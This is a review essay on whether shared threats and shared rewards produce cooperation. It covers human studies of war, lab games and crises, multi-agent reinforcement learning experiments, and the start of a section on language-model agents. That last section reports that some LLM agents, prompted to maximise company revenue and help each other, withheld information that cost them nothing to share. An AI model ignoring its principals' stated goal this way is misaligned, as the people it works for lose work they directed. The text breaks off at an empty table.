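| Antagonism to the wartime enemy | Lack of sympathy, or unwillingness to share institutions | 0.07 | 0.07 |
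| Perceived threat | Fear of the former enemy or of renewed war | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Identification with one's own side | Closeness to one's own group, or ranking it above the nation | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Trust in one's own side | Belief that most members of one's own group can be trusted | 0.05 | 0.03, uncertain |
| Group-based voting | Support for parties or candidates of one's own side | 0.12 | 0.13 |

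The gain in participation is weaker than it looks in the table. It was larger when people reported their own exposure to violence than when researchers took it from records, so active citizens may recall or mention more of what happened to them. After Barceló corrected for small studies' tendency to produce large effects, the remaining gain could be due to chance. The effect on antagonism toward the former enemy remained after the same correction and didn't depend on how researchers measured exposure. It also showed little sign of fading, although researchers in the median study took their measurements 11 years after the violence.

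The two reviews differ partly because they measured different things. Bauer and colleagues looked at generosity, trust and civic activity, mostly within groups. A villager who joins a veterans' association and helps the neighbours but refuses to speak to anyone from the other side looks like a better citizen on those measures, whereas Barceló also counted the refusal. The earlier review was also written when the field was young, and the first studies of Sierra Leone and northern Uganda had drawn attention because they found an unexpected rise in civic activity. The reviews conflict on trust and altruism, where the larger one deserves more weight, but Barceló's results support the warning that Bauer and colleagues gave about parochialism.

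The evidence that war makes people hostile is firmer than the evidence that it makes them discriminate. Some experiments compare how much money people give to a stranger from their own ethnic group with how much they give to a stranger from another. On measures of this sort, bias and distrust rose by 0.06 overall, but by 0.02 in studies with stronger designs, and that smaller estimate is uncertain. Attitudes toward people who had no part in the war, such as immigrants, hardly changed.

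In a war, each side is the other's outside threat. These studies therefore show what a threat does within each of two rival groups, but not what happens when the rivals face a third party or a natural disaster together.

### How a threat tightens a single group

Many birds and mammals draw closer to their companions immediately after a threat from outsiders, according to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*. Those with more to lose from a defeat tend to join in the conflict more, which suggests that self-interest plays a part. *Who Cries Wolf, and When?* describes the same self-interest in people, who have good reason to help a group they depend on when its survival is in doubt and to free-ride when it prospers. This gives leaders a motive to exaggerate the danger.

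Lojowska, Gross and De Dreu (2022), in *Anticipatory threat mitigates the breakdown of group cooperation*, tested a threat that cooperation could not avert. They put 105 people into groups of three. In every round, each player received 10 units of money and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters increased the pool by half and divided it equally, so each unit contributed returned only half a unit to the giver, which made the game a three-person prisoner's dilemma.

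In some blocks of ten rounds, the players knew they might get an unpleasant electric shock at any moment. In other blocks they faced only a mild tingle or nothing. The shocks came at random, hit all three players at once and did not depend on their choices. Contributions usually decline from round to round in games like this. They did so here too, but more slowly under the threat of a shock. The odds that a player would contribute nothing were also lower under threat, at 0.56 times the odds in the safe rounds.

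Because no contribution could prevent a shock, a change in the players' payoffs can't explain the higher contributions under threat. Fear may have made the players feel that they were in it together, or it may have strengthened their existing habits. An exploratory analysis favours habit, because the threat raised contributions most among people who had been generous in an earlier, separate task, though that result was only borderline. The effect was also short-lived. By the groups' second block under threat, their contributions were no longer reliably higher than in the safe rounds.

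A rival group can have a larger effect. In an experiment by the psychologists Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef, players in groups of three could keep their money or contribute it to their group. With no other group present, this was an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and players contributed 27.2% of the time. In another version, each contribution helped the player's own group by the same amount but also took money from a second group of three, whose members could do the same in return. Players in this version contributed about twice as often, 54.7% of the time, even though contributing earned them no more money than in the first version.

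People don't always need to feel attached to a group to cooperate within it against a rival. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* found that competition between groups sharply raised players' contributions to their own group, even when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round and left players little time to become loyal to anyone. The competition brought each player's interest closer to the group's, so ordinary self-interest could account for much of the increase.

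A threat can unite people even when it doesn't come from other people. In *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, Barclay and Benard (2020) described the same kind of threat to some groups as competition with other groups and to others as a danger with no human opponent. The groups that believed they faced competitors cooperated more, but the gap narrowed as the threat grew, and at the highest levels it was too small to distinguish from chance. People seem to cooperate against a rival even when little is at stake, but against a storm or a disease only when it looks serious.

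People can unite without wanting to harm outsiders. Psychologists test for a desire to harm with a game in which players can help their own group either harmlessly or in a way that also costs the other group money. Players have repeatedly shown no preference for the harmful option. In *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression*, Mifune (2022) tried to provoke aggression in 176 Japanese students by stressing that an attack would benefit their own side, but this had no effect on their aggression.

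These students had no history with the other group, while the people in Barceló's studies had often lost relatives or homes to the opposing group. Solidarity can also make an attack easier when somebody does want to attack. *Intergroup conflict* describes evidence that chimpanzees form stronger ties when they groom each other and share food before meeting a neighbouring group, and that these ties help them fight together.

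### Danger to the group and danger to the person

The economists Ori Weisel and Ro'i Zultan argue that people help their group when they believe it is in danger, but look after themselves when they believe they are personally in danger. *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* (Weisel and Zultan, 2021) reviews their tests of this idea, which used the two-group game just described. The standard instructions tell players that their earnings depend on how the two groups' total contributions compare. In the new version, the payoffs were the same, but players read that their own earnings would rise with every contribution from their group and fall with every contribution from the other.

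Under the group wording, a rival group raised cooperation slightly overall. Among people whom an earlier test had classed as prosocial, cooperation rose from 33% to 55%. Under the individual wording, a rival lowered cooperation from 61% to 31%. The starting points differ so much that the direction of each change is more informative than its size. In a later experiment, each player divided ten tokens between a private account and the conflict. Players contributed 48% of their tokens to the conflict under the group wording and 38% under the individual wording.

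The wording also changed how players thought about fighting in the conflict, so Weisel and Zultan added a version in which only one group could harm the other. The wording affected the group under attack just as it had in the original game but made no significant difference to the attackers, which suggests that the sense of shared danger matters more than the prospect of a joint fight.

Half the groups in the later experiment could discuss their plans by electronic chat. Groups that talked about helping their own members contributed more under both wordings, but talk of harming or beating the opponents was unrelated to contributions. Groups that talked more about defence contributed more under the group wording but less under the individual wording, perhaps because players in that case thought of defence as protecting their own money.

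Real-world events fit the same pattern, though many other things change along with them. After mass shootings in the United States, charitable giving rises nationally but falls in the places directly affected. Small disasters increase charitable giving by local firms, while major ones reduce it. In laboratory games after a cyclone, people who had met victims became more generous, while those who had lost property became less generous.

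A danger can strengthen a group even when it is personal, if everyone knows that it affects all of them equally. In the experiment by Lojowska and colleagues, the danger was an electric shock to each player's own hand, but the players knew that all three would feel it at the same moment. A cyclone that destroys only some houses does not meet that condition, and neither does a recession in which only some people lose their jobs.

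### Does a shared danger blur the line between groups?

All these experiments measured cooperation within a group. Flade, Klar and Imhoff (2019), in *Unite against*, used a memory test to study how a common threat affects the boundary between two groups. Participants saw eight speakers, four from each group, who made 48 statements in total. They then took a surprise quiz on who had made each statement. People who confuse speakers from the same group more often than speakers from different groups have been sorting them by group, intentionally or not. The researchers never mentioned the groups, so participants could not easily guess which answers the researchers wanted.

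In one condition, the speakers discussed a threat to both groups, and in the others they discussed something else. A statistical model then separated memory from guessing and estimated the probability that a participant who had forgotten the individual speaker would still remember the speaker's group.

| Speakers | Comparison topic | Group remembered | Common threat | Group remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
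| Black and white Americans | Everyday life | 0.35 | Islamist terrorism | 0.14 |
| Black and white Americans | Racism between the groups | 0.64 | Islamist terrorism | 0.11 |
| German men and women | Neutral topics | 0.53 | Islamist terrorism | 0.25 |
| Israeli Jews and Arabs | Everyday habits | 0.32 | Cancer | 0.09 |

The Israeli experiment is the most relevant to rivalry because its 168 participants were Jews and Arabs, and the effect appeared in both groups. When the speakers talked about the conflict, with lines such as "Jerusalem belongs to my group", the probability rose to 0.56. Danger therefore softens the boundary between the groups when it threatens both, but sharpens it when it comes from the other group.

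Flade and colleagues also had speakers discuss student life, as an example of a common goal. The result was 0.26, which did not differ reliably from the result for everyday conversation. This is a weak test of Sherif's theory, however, because statements such as "I need a quiet atmosphere to study" describe a shared experience rather than a task for which Jews and Arabs need each other.

Attention may explain part of the effect. People reading about terrorism may look less closely at who is speaking, and in the first experiment they remembered individual speakers less well. The second experiment matched threatening and non-shared statements almost word for word, and memory for individuals no longer differed reliably, but its comparison topic was itself divisive. In *Unpacking the boxes we put people in*, Flade (2020) pooled all 11 experiments in the project, including seven that the 2019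 article had left out. On average, a common threat reduced sorting by group by 0.38 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.16 to 0.60. The results varied widely, though, and an essay or video about a threat, shown before the discussion, seemed too weak to have much influence.

Forgetting which group somebody belongs to is also very different from helping them. Flade points out that it could even hinder reconciliation. People revise their opinion of a whole group only if they notice that a pleasant stranger belongs to it. This was already the weak point of the contact experiments, in which people warmed to the individuals they met but much less to the group.

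### Scarce resources

Rivals facing a common threat can still compete for the resources they need to survive it. In *Unity or Estrangement Under Crises?*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied responses to pandemics and earthquakes. The threat made people more willing to cooperate with another group, for example on controlling an outbreak or building a public medical system, when they thought resources were plentiful. This effect was weaker when they thought resources were scarce.

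The stag hunt helps explain the weakening. With a threatened loss of 5 and a cost of 3, contributing was the better choice if the other player was at least 20% likely to contribute. Scarcity raises the cost of contributing. At a cost of 4, the required probability doubles to 40%, and at a cost of 6 it is 80%. Above 7, a player does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, so the threat no longer encourages cooperation.

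An outside threat probably makes relations between groups worse than before only if the groups see each other as competitors for the remaining resources. *Global Crisis Frame Matters for Unity* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies with 840 people, about war, air pollution and climate change. Cooperation between groups increased when the crisis was described as a threat to safety and decreased when it was described as a threat to resources. In the climate study, the descriptions had this effect by changing how far people pursued their own group's interests.

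An outside threat can unite groups when protecting one also protects the other, and divide them when they need the same scarce supplies. Preventing infections in one country during an epidemic often makes its neighbour safer, because those infections can't spread across the border. But a litre of water or a dose of vaccine can go to only one of them. Most real crises involve both situations, so the same pandemic can bring two countries together over warning systems and set them against each other over medical supplies.

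### Old quarrels and disagreement about "we"

*Opposing and Promoting Effects* (2025) reports that common threats can promote cooperation between groups or work against it, depending partly on the groups' existing relations. One likely reason is that a bad history creates the distrust that makes players hold back in a stag hunt.

A bad history can also affect who counts as being on the same side. In *An Online experiment during the 2020 US-Iran crisis*, Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,670 Republicans and Democrats between October 2019 and January 2020. Each read a news article about prehistoric drawings, about Fourth of July celebrations, or about Russia, Iran and China plotting against American interests. They then estimated what percentage of recent immigrants had been to college, and could earn more by being accurate. Next they saw an estimate about 50 percentage points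 away from their own and could revise their answer. They were told the estimate came from a member of the other party, but a program generated it.

Republicans who had read about the foreign plot moved less towards the supposed Democrat than those who had read about the drawings. Democrats listened about as much whichever article they had read. If a common enemy united rivals, both groups should have listened more to the other party after reading about the plot. The Fourth of July article did not make Republicans listen less, so patriotism in general does not explain the effect.

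On 3 January 2020, while the study was running, American forces killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and many people feared a war. Republicans who took part after that date moved even less towards the Democrat's estimate than those who took part before, whichever article they had read.

Jahani and colleagues attribute this to how each party understands the word "American". After reading the article about the plot, Republicans identified more strongly as American but felt no closer to Democrats, while Democrats identified less strongly as American. An appeal to a larger group can backfire if its members disagree about who belongs to it. In an earlier survey, 36% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats saw the other party as a threat to the nation's well-being. People who see the other party that way may take a foreign threat as another reason to distrust it.

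However, every participant in the experiment saw an estimate from the other party, and nobody saw one from their own party. Republicans who had just read about a foreign plot might have been warier of any stranger's guess, not just a Democrat's, especially if it was 50 points from their own guess. The comparison before and after Soleimani's death has the same limitation, and different people may have signed up once the crisis began. The task also had nothing to do with Iran, and reading about an enemy gave neither party a reason to need the other. The result therefore counts against the idea that a common enemy is enough by itself to unite people, but not against the idea that joint work on a common problem can unite them.

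A shared threat can also strengthen people's attachment to a group that is too small to deal with it alone. In three studies with 955 people, *Common threats promote patriotism* (2026) found that threats such as pandemics and economic crises strengthen people's attachment to their own country. That may bring together citizens of different regions or classes, but responding to an epidemic that crosses borders also requires cooperation between countries, which stronger patriotism does not obviously help.

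### Which threats can unite two rivals?

A threat from a rival group tends to make each group more united internally and drive the two further apart, as both the war studies and the Israeli memory experiment found. *The Intergroup and Intragroup Dynamics of Group Threat*, a review of the wider research, reaches the same conclusion and adds that a threat from inside a group may weaken the group but improve its relations with others.

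An enemy outside both groups has a better chance of uniting them, provided that both fear it and neither suspects the other of sympathising with it. These conditions can be hard to meet. When Flade and colleagues planned their Israeli experiment, they could not think of a realistic third party that would threaten Israelis and Palestinians equally, so they chose cancer as the shared threat. Sherif's objection applies even where such an enemy exists, since the alliance may only replace the conflict between the two groups with one between them and their enemy.

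The most promising threat is therefore a danger not caused by people that threatens both groups' safety, leaves them enough resources to respond and requires both to contribute. If the threat is a virus, for example, neither group can accuse the other of siding with it, though each can still accuse the other of spreading it. There is much less evidence that such threats unite separate groups than that threats make each group more cohesive. The evidence comes mainly from the memory experiments and the crisis studies by Miao and colleagues, while dozens of studies in Barceló's review show that attitudes hardened after real wars.

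The groups also need regular dealings with each other. *Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization* argues that a common enemy gives groups an interest in returning each other's help, but that they can act on it only if members of different groups meet repeatedly. Otherwise, cooperation stays within each group, and the groups most likely leave each other alone.

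## Do agents trained on a shared reward learn to cooperate?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the designer decides how much the others' gains count toward each agent's reward. A researcher can train some agents on their own gains and others on the whole group's gains in the same game, then compare what they do. Psychologists can tell people about a crisis or give them a shared task, such as pulling a truck, but they can't set how much each person values the others' gains.

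### Team games without rivals

Most research on teams of learning agents uses a model called a Dec-POMDP, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each step, every agent observes part of the current situation and uses its policy to choose an action. The situation and the combined actions determine how likely each possible next situation is. They also determine a single reward, which all the agents receive. Training searches for the set of policies with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count slightly less, for example because they are multiplied by 0.99 for each step of delay.

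Learning to cooperate is hard even when all agents have the same goal, as *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains. Each agent sees only part of the situation. Its teammates are learning at the same time, so an action that worked earlier in training may stop working. The number of combined actions grows exponentially with the size of the team, so five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations at every step. A single shared reward also makes it hard to tell how much each agent contributed to the result, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

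Researchers have mainly used three games to test this. In Overcooked, cooks prepare and deliver soup together in a cramped kitchen. In Hanabi, a card game for two to five players, players see everyone's cards except their own and must use a limited supply of hints to play the cards in the right order. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one unit, sees only what is nearby, and fights alongside its teammates against an army run by the game's built-in program. Newer versions make coordination harder. SMACv2, the StarCraft successor, randomises the units and their starting positions so that agents can't win by repeating a memorised routine, and OvercookedV2 gives the cooks different information from one another.

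Both the old and new versions give every agent the same reward. They test coordination, but they can't show whether a shared reward ends rivalry, because no player can gain at a teammate's expense. The StarCraft challenge also includes a common enemy, but the units on each side were not rivals to begin with. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, an early experiment by Liu, Lever and colleagues, trained simulated football players against rival teams. The players first moved at random, then chased the ball, and later showed signs of cooperation. Competition between teams can therefore teach teamwork, but these teammates were on the same side from the start.

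Researchers sometimes remove the rivalry between agents by giving them a shared reward. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, presents a method for agents that communicate and tests it on four games from a suite in which players normally earn separate rewards. In these tests, every agent received the sum of all the rewards. This is a reasonable way to study communication, but it doesn't compare selfish agents with agents that have a common interest.

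### Games that reward selfishness

Researchers make that comparison using sequential social dilemmas, games in which cooperating and defecting are patterns of behaviour spread over many small actions. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine such games, defines them by three conditions. First, agents do better if they all cooperate than if they all defect. Second, a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors. Third, an agent does better by defecting than by cooperating when few others cooperate, when many do, or in both cases.

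The researchers call the first temptation fear and the second greed. A stag hunt has only fear, chicken has only greed, and the prisoner's dilemma has both.

Melting Pot, a suite that DeepMind released in 2021, contains many games of this kind. In Clean Up, seven agents each earn a point for every apple they pick in an orchard. Apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, and cleaning the river earns nothing. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain, and a patch that the agents have picked bare never recovers. Every agent gains from a clean river or a full orchard, but each gains most if the others do the cleaning or hold back from picking.

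*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) compared agents that learned from their own rewards with agents that learned from the group's average reward. The table shows the average score per agent when the trained agents played with their training partners. In each cell, the first number is for agents trained on their own reward and the second is for agents trained on the group's. A3C, OPRE and V-MPO are three learning methods.

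| Game | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 → 37 | 0 → 73 | 0 → 189 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 → 20 | 7 → 23 | 7 → 19 |
| Commons Harvest, open | 16 → 51 | 16 → 64 | 16 → 66 |
| Stag hunt | 30 → 26 | 30 → 42 | 27 → 25 |
| Commons Harvest, closed | 51 → 17 | 53 → 28 | 99 → 26 |
| Metabolic Cycles | 82 → 49 | 238 → 5 | 186 → 74 |

In the first three games, the group reward clearly helped. Selfish agents in Clean Up earned nothing, because no apples grew without enough cleaning. In the open version of Commons Harvest, selfish agents scored about 16, while agents that moved at random scored 30. Training had made the selfish agents good at picking apples, so they destroyed the orchard.

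In the last two games, the group reward made things worse. The closed version of Commons Harvest puts the apples in rooms that a single player can guard. An agent that holds a room keeps the benefit of leaving some apples to regrow, so private control had already solved much of the overharvesting problem. Metabolic Cycles requires players to carry molecules to keep two chemical cycles running. The researchers suspected that agents trained on an average of everyone's rewards had trouble learning which of their own actions helped, and that some became "lazy".

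These figures come from one training run per method and game, so a small difference like the fall from 27 to 25 in the stag hunt means little. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which more than doubled the size of the suite and averaged over three runs, found much the same result. In tests that mostly involved unfamiliar partners, agents trained on the group's reward did worse overall than selfish ones. The group-reward agents did best in Clean Up, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, and the open and partnership versions of Commons Harvest.

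Later results are more favourable to the group reward. Guo and colleagues used a different learning method to train agents on nine games, adapted mainly from Melting Pot, and full sharing beat selfish training in all nine. In the closed version of Commons Harvest, where sharing had badly hurt performance in 2021, agents scored 338 with full sharing and 71 with selfish training. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2021 results, because the maps and scoring differ and all agents in the newer experiment learned through one common network. But the reversal suggests that the earlier failure had more to do with the training method or the map than with the dilemma.

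The number of agents also matters. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained selfish agents in Commons Harvest and gradually added players. Groups of two to four kept the orchard alive in all five runs, but groups of five to seven picked it bare. An agent that picks an apple keeps the whole point, while all the players share the loss from slower regrowth. Each agent's share of that loss shrinks as the group grows, until overharvesting benefits the agent that does it. Some small groups can therefore avoid depleting a shared resource without any change to their rewards.

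### Sharing part of the reward

A designer doesn't have to choose between purely individual and purely common rewards. OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019, used a mixture of the two. Its developers describe the formula in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019):

r_i = (1 − t) × own reward + t × team average

Here r_i is the reward that agent i learns from, and t, which the developers called "team spirit", runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one of five teammates earns 10 points and the others earn nothing, so the team average is 2. With t = 0.2, the earner receives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 and each teammate receives 0.4. With t = 0.8, the earner receives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 and each teammate receives 1.6. The total is 10 in both cases. A teammate's point is worth about 5% as much to an agent as a point of its own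 when t = 0.2, and about 44% as much when t = 0.8.

The same formula shows when sharing resolves a prisoner's dilemma. In the two-player version where contributing means giving up 3 points, a player who contributes loses a net 1 point and gives the other player 2, so the team average rises by 0.5. With t = 0.5, contributing changes the player's reward by 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, so the player should still not contribute. With t = 0.8, the change is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the player should contribute. The break-even point is t = 2/3, which gives the other player's points half the weight of the player's own, the same threshold as before.

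OpenAI's developers wanted to end up with t = 1, where each agent receives a fifth of everyone's rewards, because only the team's victory counts in Dota 2. They used lower values early in training, when the agents were still learning to move and fight, because sharing rewards makes it difficult for an agent to tell whether its own attack was any good. Some rewards, including the one for winning, went to all five agents whatever the value of t, so the agents had a strong common interest even when t was at its lowest.

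OpenAI Five moved from partial to full reward sharing. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, asked whether full sharing is best. They divided six agents in a version of Clean Up into three pairs and varied how much each agent's reward depended on its own score, its pair's average and the average of all six. They kept each mixture fixed throughout training and ran it eight times.

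Agents trained only on their own scores did worst. Full sharing among all six gave an average reward of 230.3, while a mixture of 20% own score and 80% group average gave 305.5, or 33% more. The difference came from how the agents divided the work. Under full sharing, four of the six typically cleaned the river and only two picked apples. The cleaners received so much reward from the two pickers' apples that they never learned to pick for themselves, although the orchard could have supported more pickers. Under the mixture, two cleaned and four picked.

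Sharing with a single partner worked almost as well. Agents whose reward was 20% their own score and 80% their pair's average earned an average of 299.4, although they had no stake in the other two pairs. In two of the three pairs, one partner cleaned while the other picked, which kept the river clean enough for everyone. When the weight on the pair's average fell to 60%, only one pair fully divided the work, and average earnings dropped to 249.8. A whole population can therefore benefit from cooperation within small teams, at least where the teams produce something everyone uses.

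Guo and colleagues found a similar peak in Clean Up. They measured reward sharing as the increase in an agent's reward when another agent earns a point, as a percentage of the increase when it earns the point itself. At 0%, agents are purely selfish, and at 100%, everyone receives the same reward. The table gives results for five of their nine games. In Gift Refinement, agents can give away tokens, which then become more valuable.

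| Game | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |
| Commons Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Commons Harvest, closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

On this scale, Radke and colleagues' best mixture for six agents is 40%, close to the 50% that worked best here. The agreement is encouraging because the two groups used different versions of the game. Both groups suspect some self-interest helps because agents can then tell more clearly which of their own actions led to rewards, but neither tested this explanation separately.

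Sharing 50% of the reward gave the best result in only four of the nine games, and in two of those it beat full sharing by only 2% to 4%. The other five did best with full sharing. In Gift Refinement, even reducing sharing to 75% lowered the agents' score by about a third, probably because an agent that values its own tokens even slightly more than others' is better off receiving gifts than giving them. Clean Up needs different agents to do different jobs, so it benefits most from clear individual feedback. In the open orchard, every agent has the same job of leaving the last apple unpicked, and any remaining selfishness makes that harder.

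Agents can also care too little about themselves. Guo and colleagues tried an alternative reward that pushed agents towards altruism, with the gains going to others. In the open orchard, some agents then left apples on the trees for others to take, and in extreme cases picked none. The group scored about 255, far more than selfish agents scored but well below the 420 it earned when all the agents shared the same reward.

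If sharing reward has drawbacks, or if agents belong to different owners, it is more useful to ask how little sharing is enough. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) measures this for simple games with the self-interest level, the largest fraction of its own reward that each player can keep, passing the rest to the others, while everyone still prefers to cooperate. This level is two-thirds in the two-player prisoner's dilemma above and three-quarters in one of the paper's own examples.

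Willis and colleagues extended the idea to Melting Pot, where nobody can calculate the answer directly. They took agents that had already learned to be selfish and made them exchange more of their rewards in stages. In one seven-agent game, the group earned 295 when each agent kept 33% of its own reward, and 540 when each kept 29%. Sharing more than that brought no further gain. Some of the jump may reflect extra practice, since the agents went on training at each stage. Still, it suggests that cooperation can appear quite suddenly once sharing passes a certain point.

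### Cooperating with strangers

All of these scores come from agents playing with the partners they trained with. Agents that have learned to cooperate with one another often fail with unfamiliar partners, even when they have no conflict of interest.

The simplest reason agents can fail to cooperate with strangers is that they have learned different conventions. In one Melting Pot game, Pure Coordination, players collect tokens of three colours and score when they meet someone who has chosen the same colour. All three colours are worth the same. In the 2021 experiments, agents trained with A3C scored 4.4 with their usual partners. When one of them joined seven strangers who all collected the same colour, it scored between 1.1 and 2.7, depending on the colour. It needed to watch what the others were collecting and copy them, but it had mostly learned to rely on a colour its group had already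 settled on.

Specialised roles cause a similar problem. In Metabolic Cycles, the selfish OPRE agents scored 238 with their training partners, each of which had learned its own part of the process. When the researchers filled every position with copies of a single agent, the score fell to 1.5. A division of labour like the one in Clean Up can make a team efficient but fragile, because each member depends on someone else doing the other job.

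Agents trained on a shared reward learn to cooperate, but because all their training partners cooperate too, they never learn what to do with a partner who doesn't. In the stag hunt, the OPRE agents trained on the group's reward scored 42 among themselves, compared with 30 for selfish agents. The researchers then placed agents in a population that mostly hunted hares, where the sensible response is to hunt hares too. There, the selfish agents scored 26 and the group-reward agents scored 2.

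On average, though, strangers earned more when they played with agents trained on the group's reward than with selfish ones. Whether the training succeeded therefore depends on whose score matters. The population as a whole would be better off with cooperative agents, but an owner who sends an agent to deal with other people's agents may prefer a selfish one.

Agents may also get in the way of partners they did not train with. In one test of a cooking game in *Melting Pot 2.0*, a partner that moved at random did better than any of the trained newcomers, because it mostly stayed out of a competent cook's way while the trained agents interfered.

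Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work with new partners without any practice. One way to teach it is to vary the partners during training. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent to play the cooking game Overcooked with a diverse set of other agents, so it can't rely on a convention that only one partner shares. The agent performed strongly with new AI partners and with people, although its training used no human data.

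That result came from a game in which all players share the same goal. The more recent *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) also studies adaptation where interests may conflict. Its agents learn alongside teammates with fixed policies in Melting Pot games, including Clean Up, chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. An agent joining such a group has to learn both how the others behave and whether cooperating with them is in its interest.

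Training on many kinds of games does not automatically solve that second problem. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained agents on a range of public-goods games. Two players, each with four coins, decided whether to put them in a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by a factor *f* and divided it equally. If *f* is 0.5, half of any contribution is lost. If *f* is 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players get 6 if they both contribute and 4 if neither does, but a player who holds back while the other contributes gets 7. If *f* is 3.5, contributing is best whatever the other player does.

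The agents saw only an imprecise estimate of *f*, so they could not be sure how closely their interests aligned. This uncertainty substantially reduced cooperation, even in games where each agent would have earned the most by contributing. Unclear incentives can therefore prevent cooperation between agents whose interests do not conflict, much as people failed to avert a loss when they did not know the threshold for doing so.

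Two additions raised cooperation in both the mixed-motive games and the fully cooperative ones. The first was a reputation system, in which an agent earned a good reputation by cooperating with partners in good standing and refusing to cooperate with the rest. The second was an extra reward equal to what the agent would have earned by playing against itself, which encourages actions that work well when both sides choose them.

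### One policy, many interests

Developers often give a population of agents the same policy so that one network can learn from every agent's experience. Agents that share a policy do not necessarily share an interest. The language-model team in *Avalon-M1* had both a common policy and a common reward. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) studied agents that had only the common policy.

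In one simulation, 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 1 each and two defectors earned 0. In a typical setting, an agent that defected against a cooperator earned 1.25, and the cooperator lost 0.25. Each agent learned from the average of its own four payoffs and could see only its own and its neighbours' last moves. All 900 shared one network, trained on all their experiences, to estimate the value of cooperating and defecting.

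Agents that learn by trial and error have to explore, which means sometimes trying an action that does not currently look best. Weng and Lee varied how much the agents explored during training. They then stopped the learning, set exploration to the same low level in every case, and counted how often the agents cooperated. The more the agents had explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards, and the decline was larger when defection was more rewarding. The pattern held across 30 repetitions, and also for populations of 1,600 and 2,500.

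The network settled on stable estimates, so training had not obviously broken down. But as exploration increased, its estimates for cooperating and defecting moved closer together until they were almost the same. Weng and Lee attribute this to observations becoming ambiguous. Four cooperating neighbours might be reliable partners, or they might be defectors trying something at random. The network received both kinds of experience from hundreds of agents and could not distinguish them.

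If that is right, giving the network information about the amount of exploration should help. Giving it either the current level of exploration or the stage of training brought limited and unreliable improvements. When it received both, cooperation held steady and rose slightly as exploration increased. The payoffs had not changed, so incentives alone can't explain the original decline.

Weng and Lee also divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. This made cooperation less sensitive to heavy exploration, which they count as a remedy, but the agents cooperated much less in general. To mark the point at which cooperation collapsed, Weng and Lee used a cooperation rate of 55% for the single network and 15% for the ten separate ones.

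The experiment covers one learning method and one simple game, and it does not test a shared reward. Radke and colleagues tested one in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 25 agents in five teams. Agents trained only on their team's average reward soon cooperated with their teammates. When cooperating meant giving up little reward, almost all of them also cooperated with members of other teams, with whom they shared no reward, even though the researchers calculated that defecting against a random partner would have earned more. The researchers suspect that the strong rewards from cooperating with teammates affected how the agents treated everyone else. When cooperating meant giving up more, agents trained only on team reward failed to learn to cooperate in some settings.

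## Do language-model agents cooperate when they share a goal or a rival?

Researchers can give an agent a shared goal by training it or by telling it. The agents in Clean Up learned theirs through training on a group reward. In most experiments with language-model agents, the researcher instead writes the goal into the prompt, the text a model receives before it acts, and does not train the model further. The agent can then pursue a new goal without practice, but it keeps the habits it learned in earlier training.

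### Free help that some agents withhold

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents with a common goal help each other when helping requires no sacrifice. Ten copies of one model worked for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Between them they held 100 pieces of information, and each agent always had two tasks that each required four particular pieces. A public directory listed who held what. Agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they liked, and they kept a copy of anything they sent. The prompt gave every agent the same goal of maximising the company's total revenue and cooperating with the others.

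Only the agent that submitted a task earned money for it, so sending information did not affect the sender's own earnings. A selfish agent had no reason to help or to refuse, while an agent that followed the instruction would always help. A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting immediately.

To separate unwillingness from incompetence, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the necessary requests, and the agents only had to answer them and submit their work. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The researchers also tried two remedies without automation. One told agents to ask for what they needed, send what others asked for, and submit as soon as they could. The other paid the sender $1,000 for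 each piece, a tenth of what a task earned. The table shows the tasks completed as a percentage of 204, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No changes | Requests automated | Replies automated | Steps spelled out | Bonus for sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
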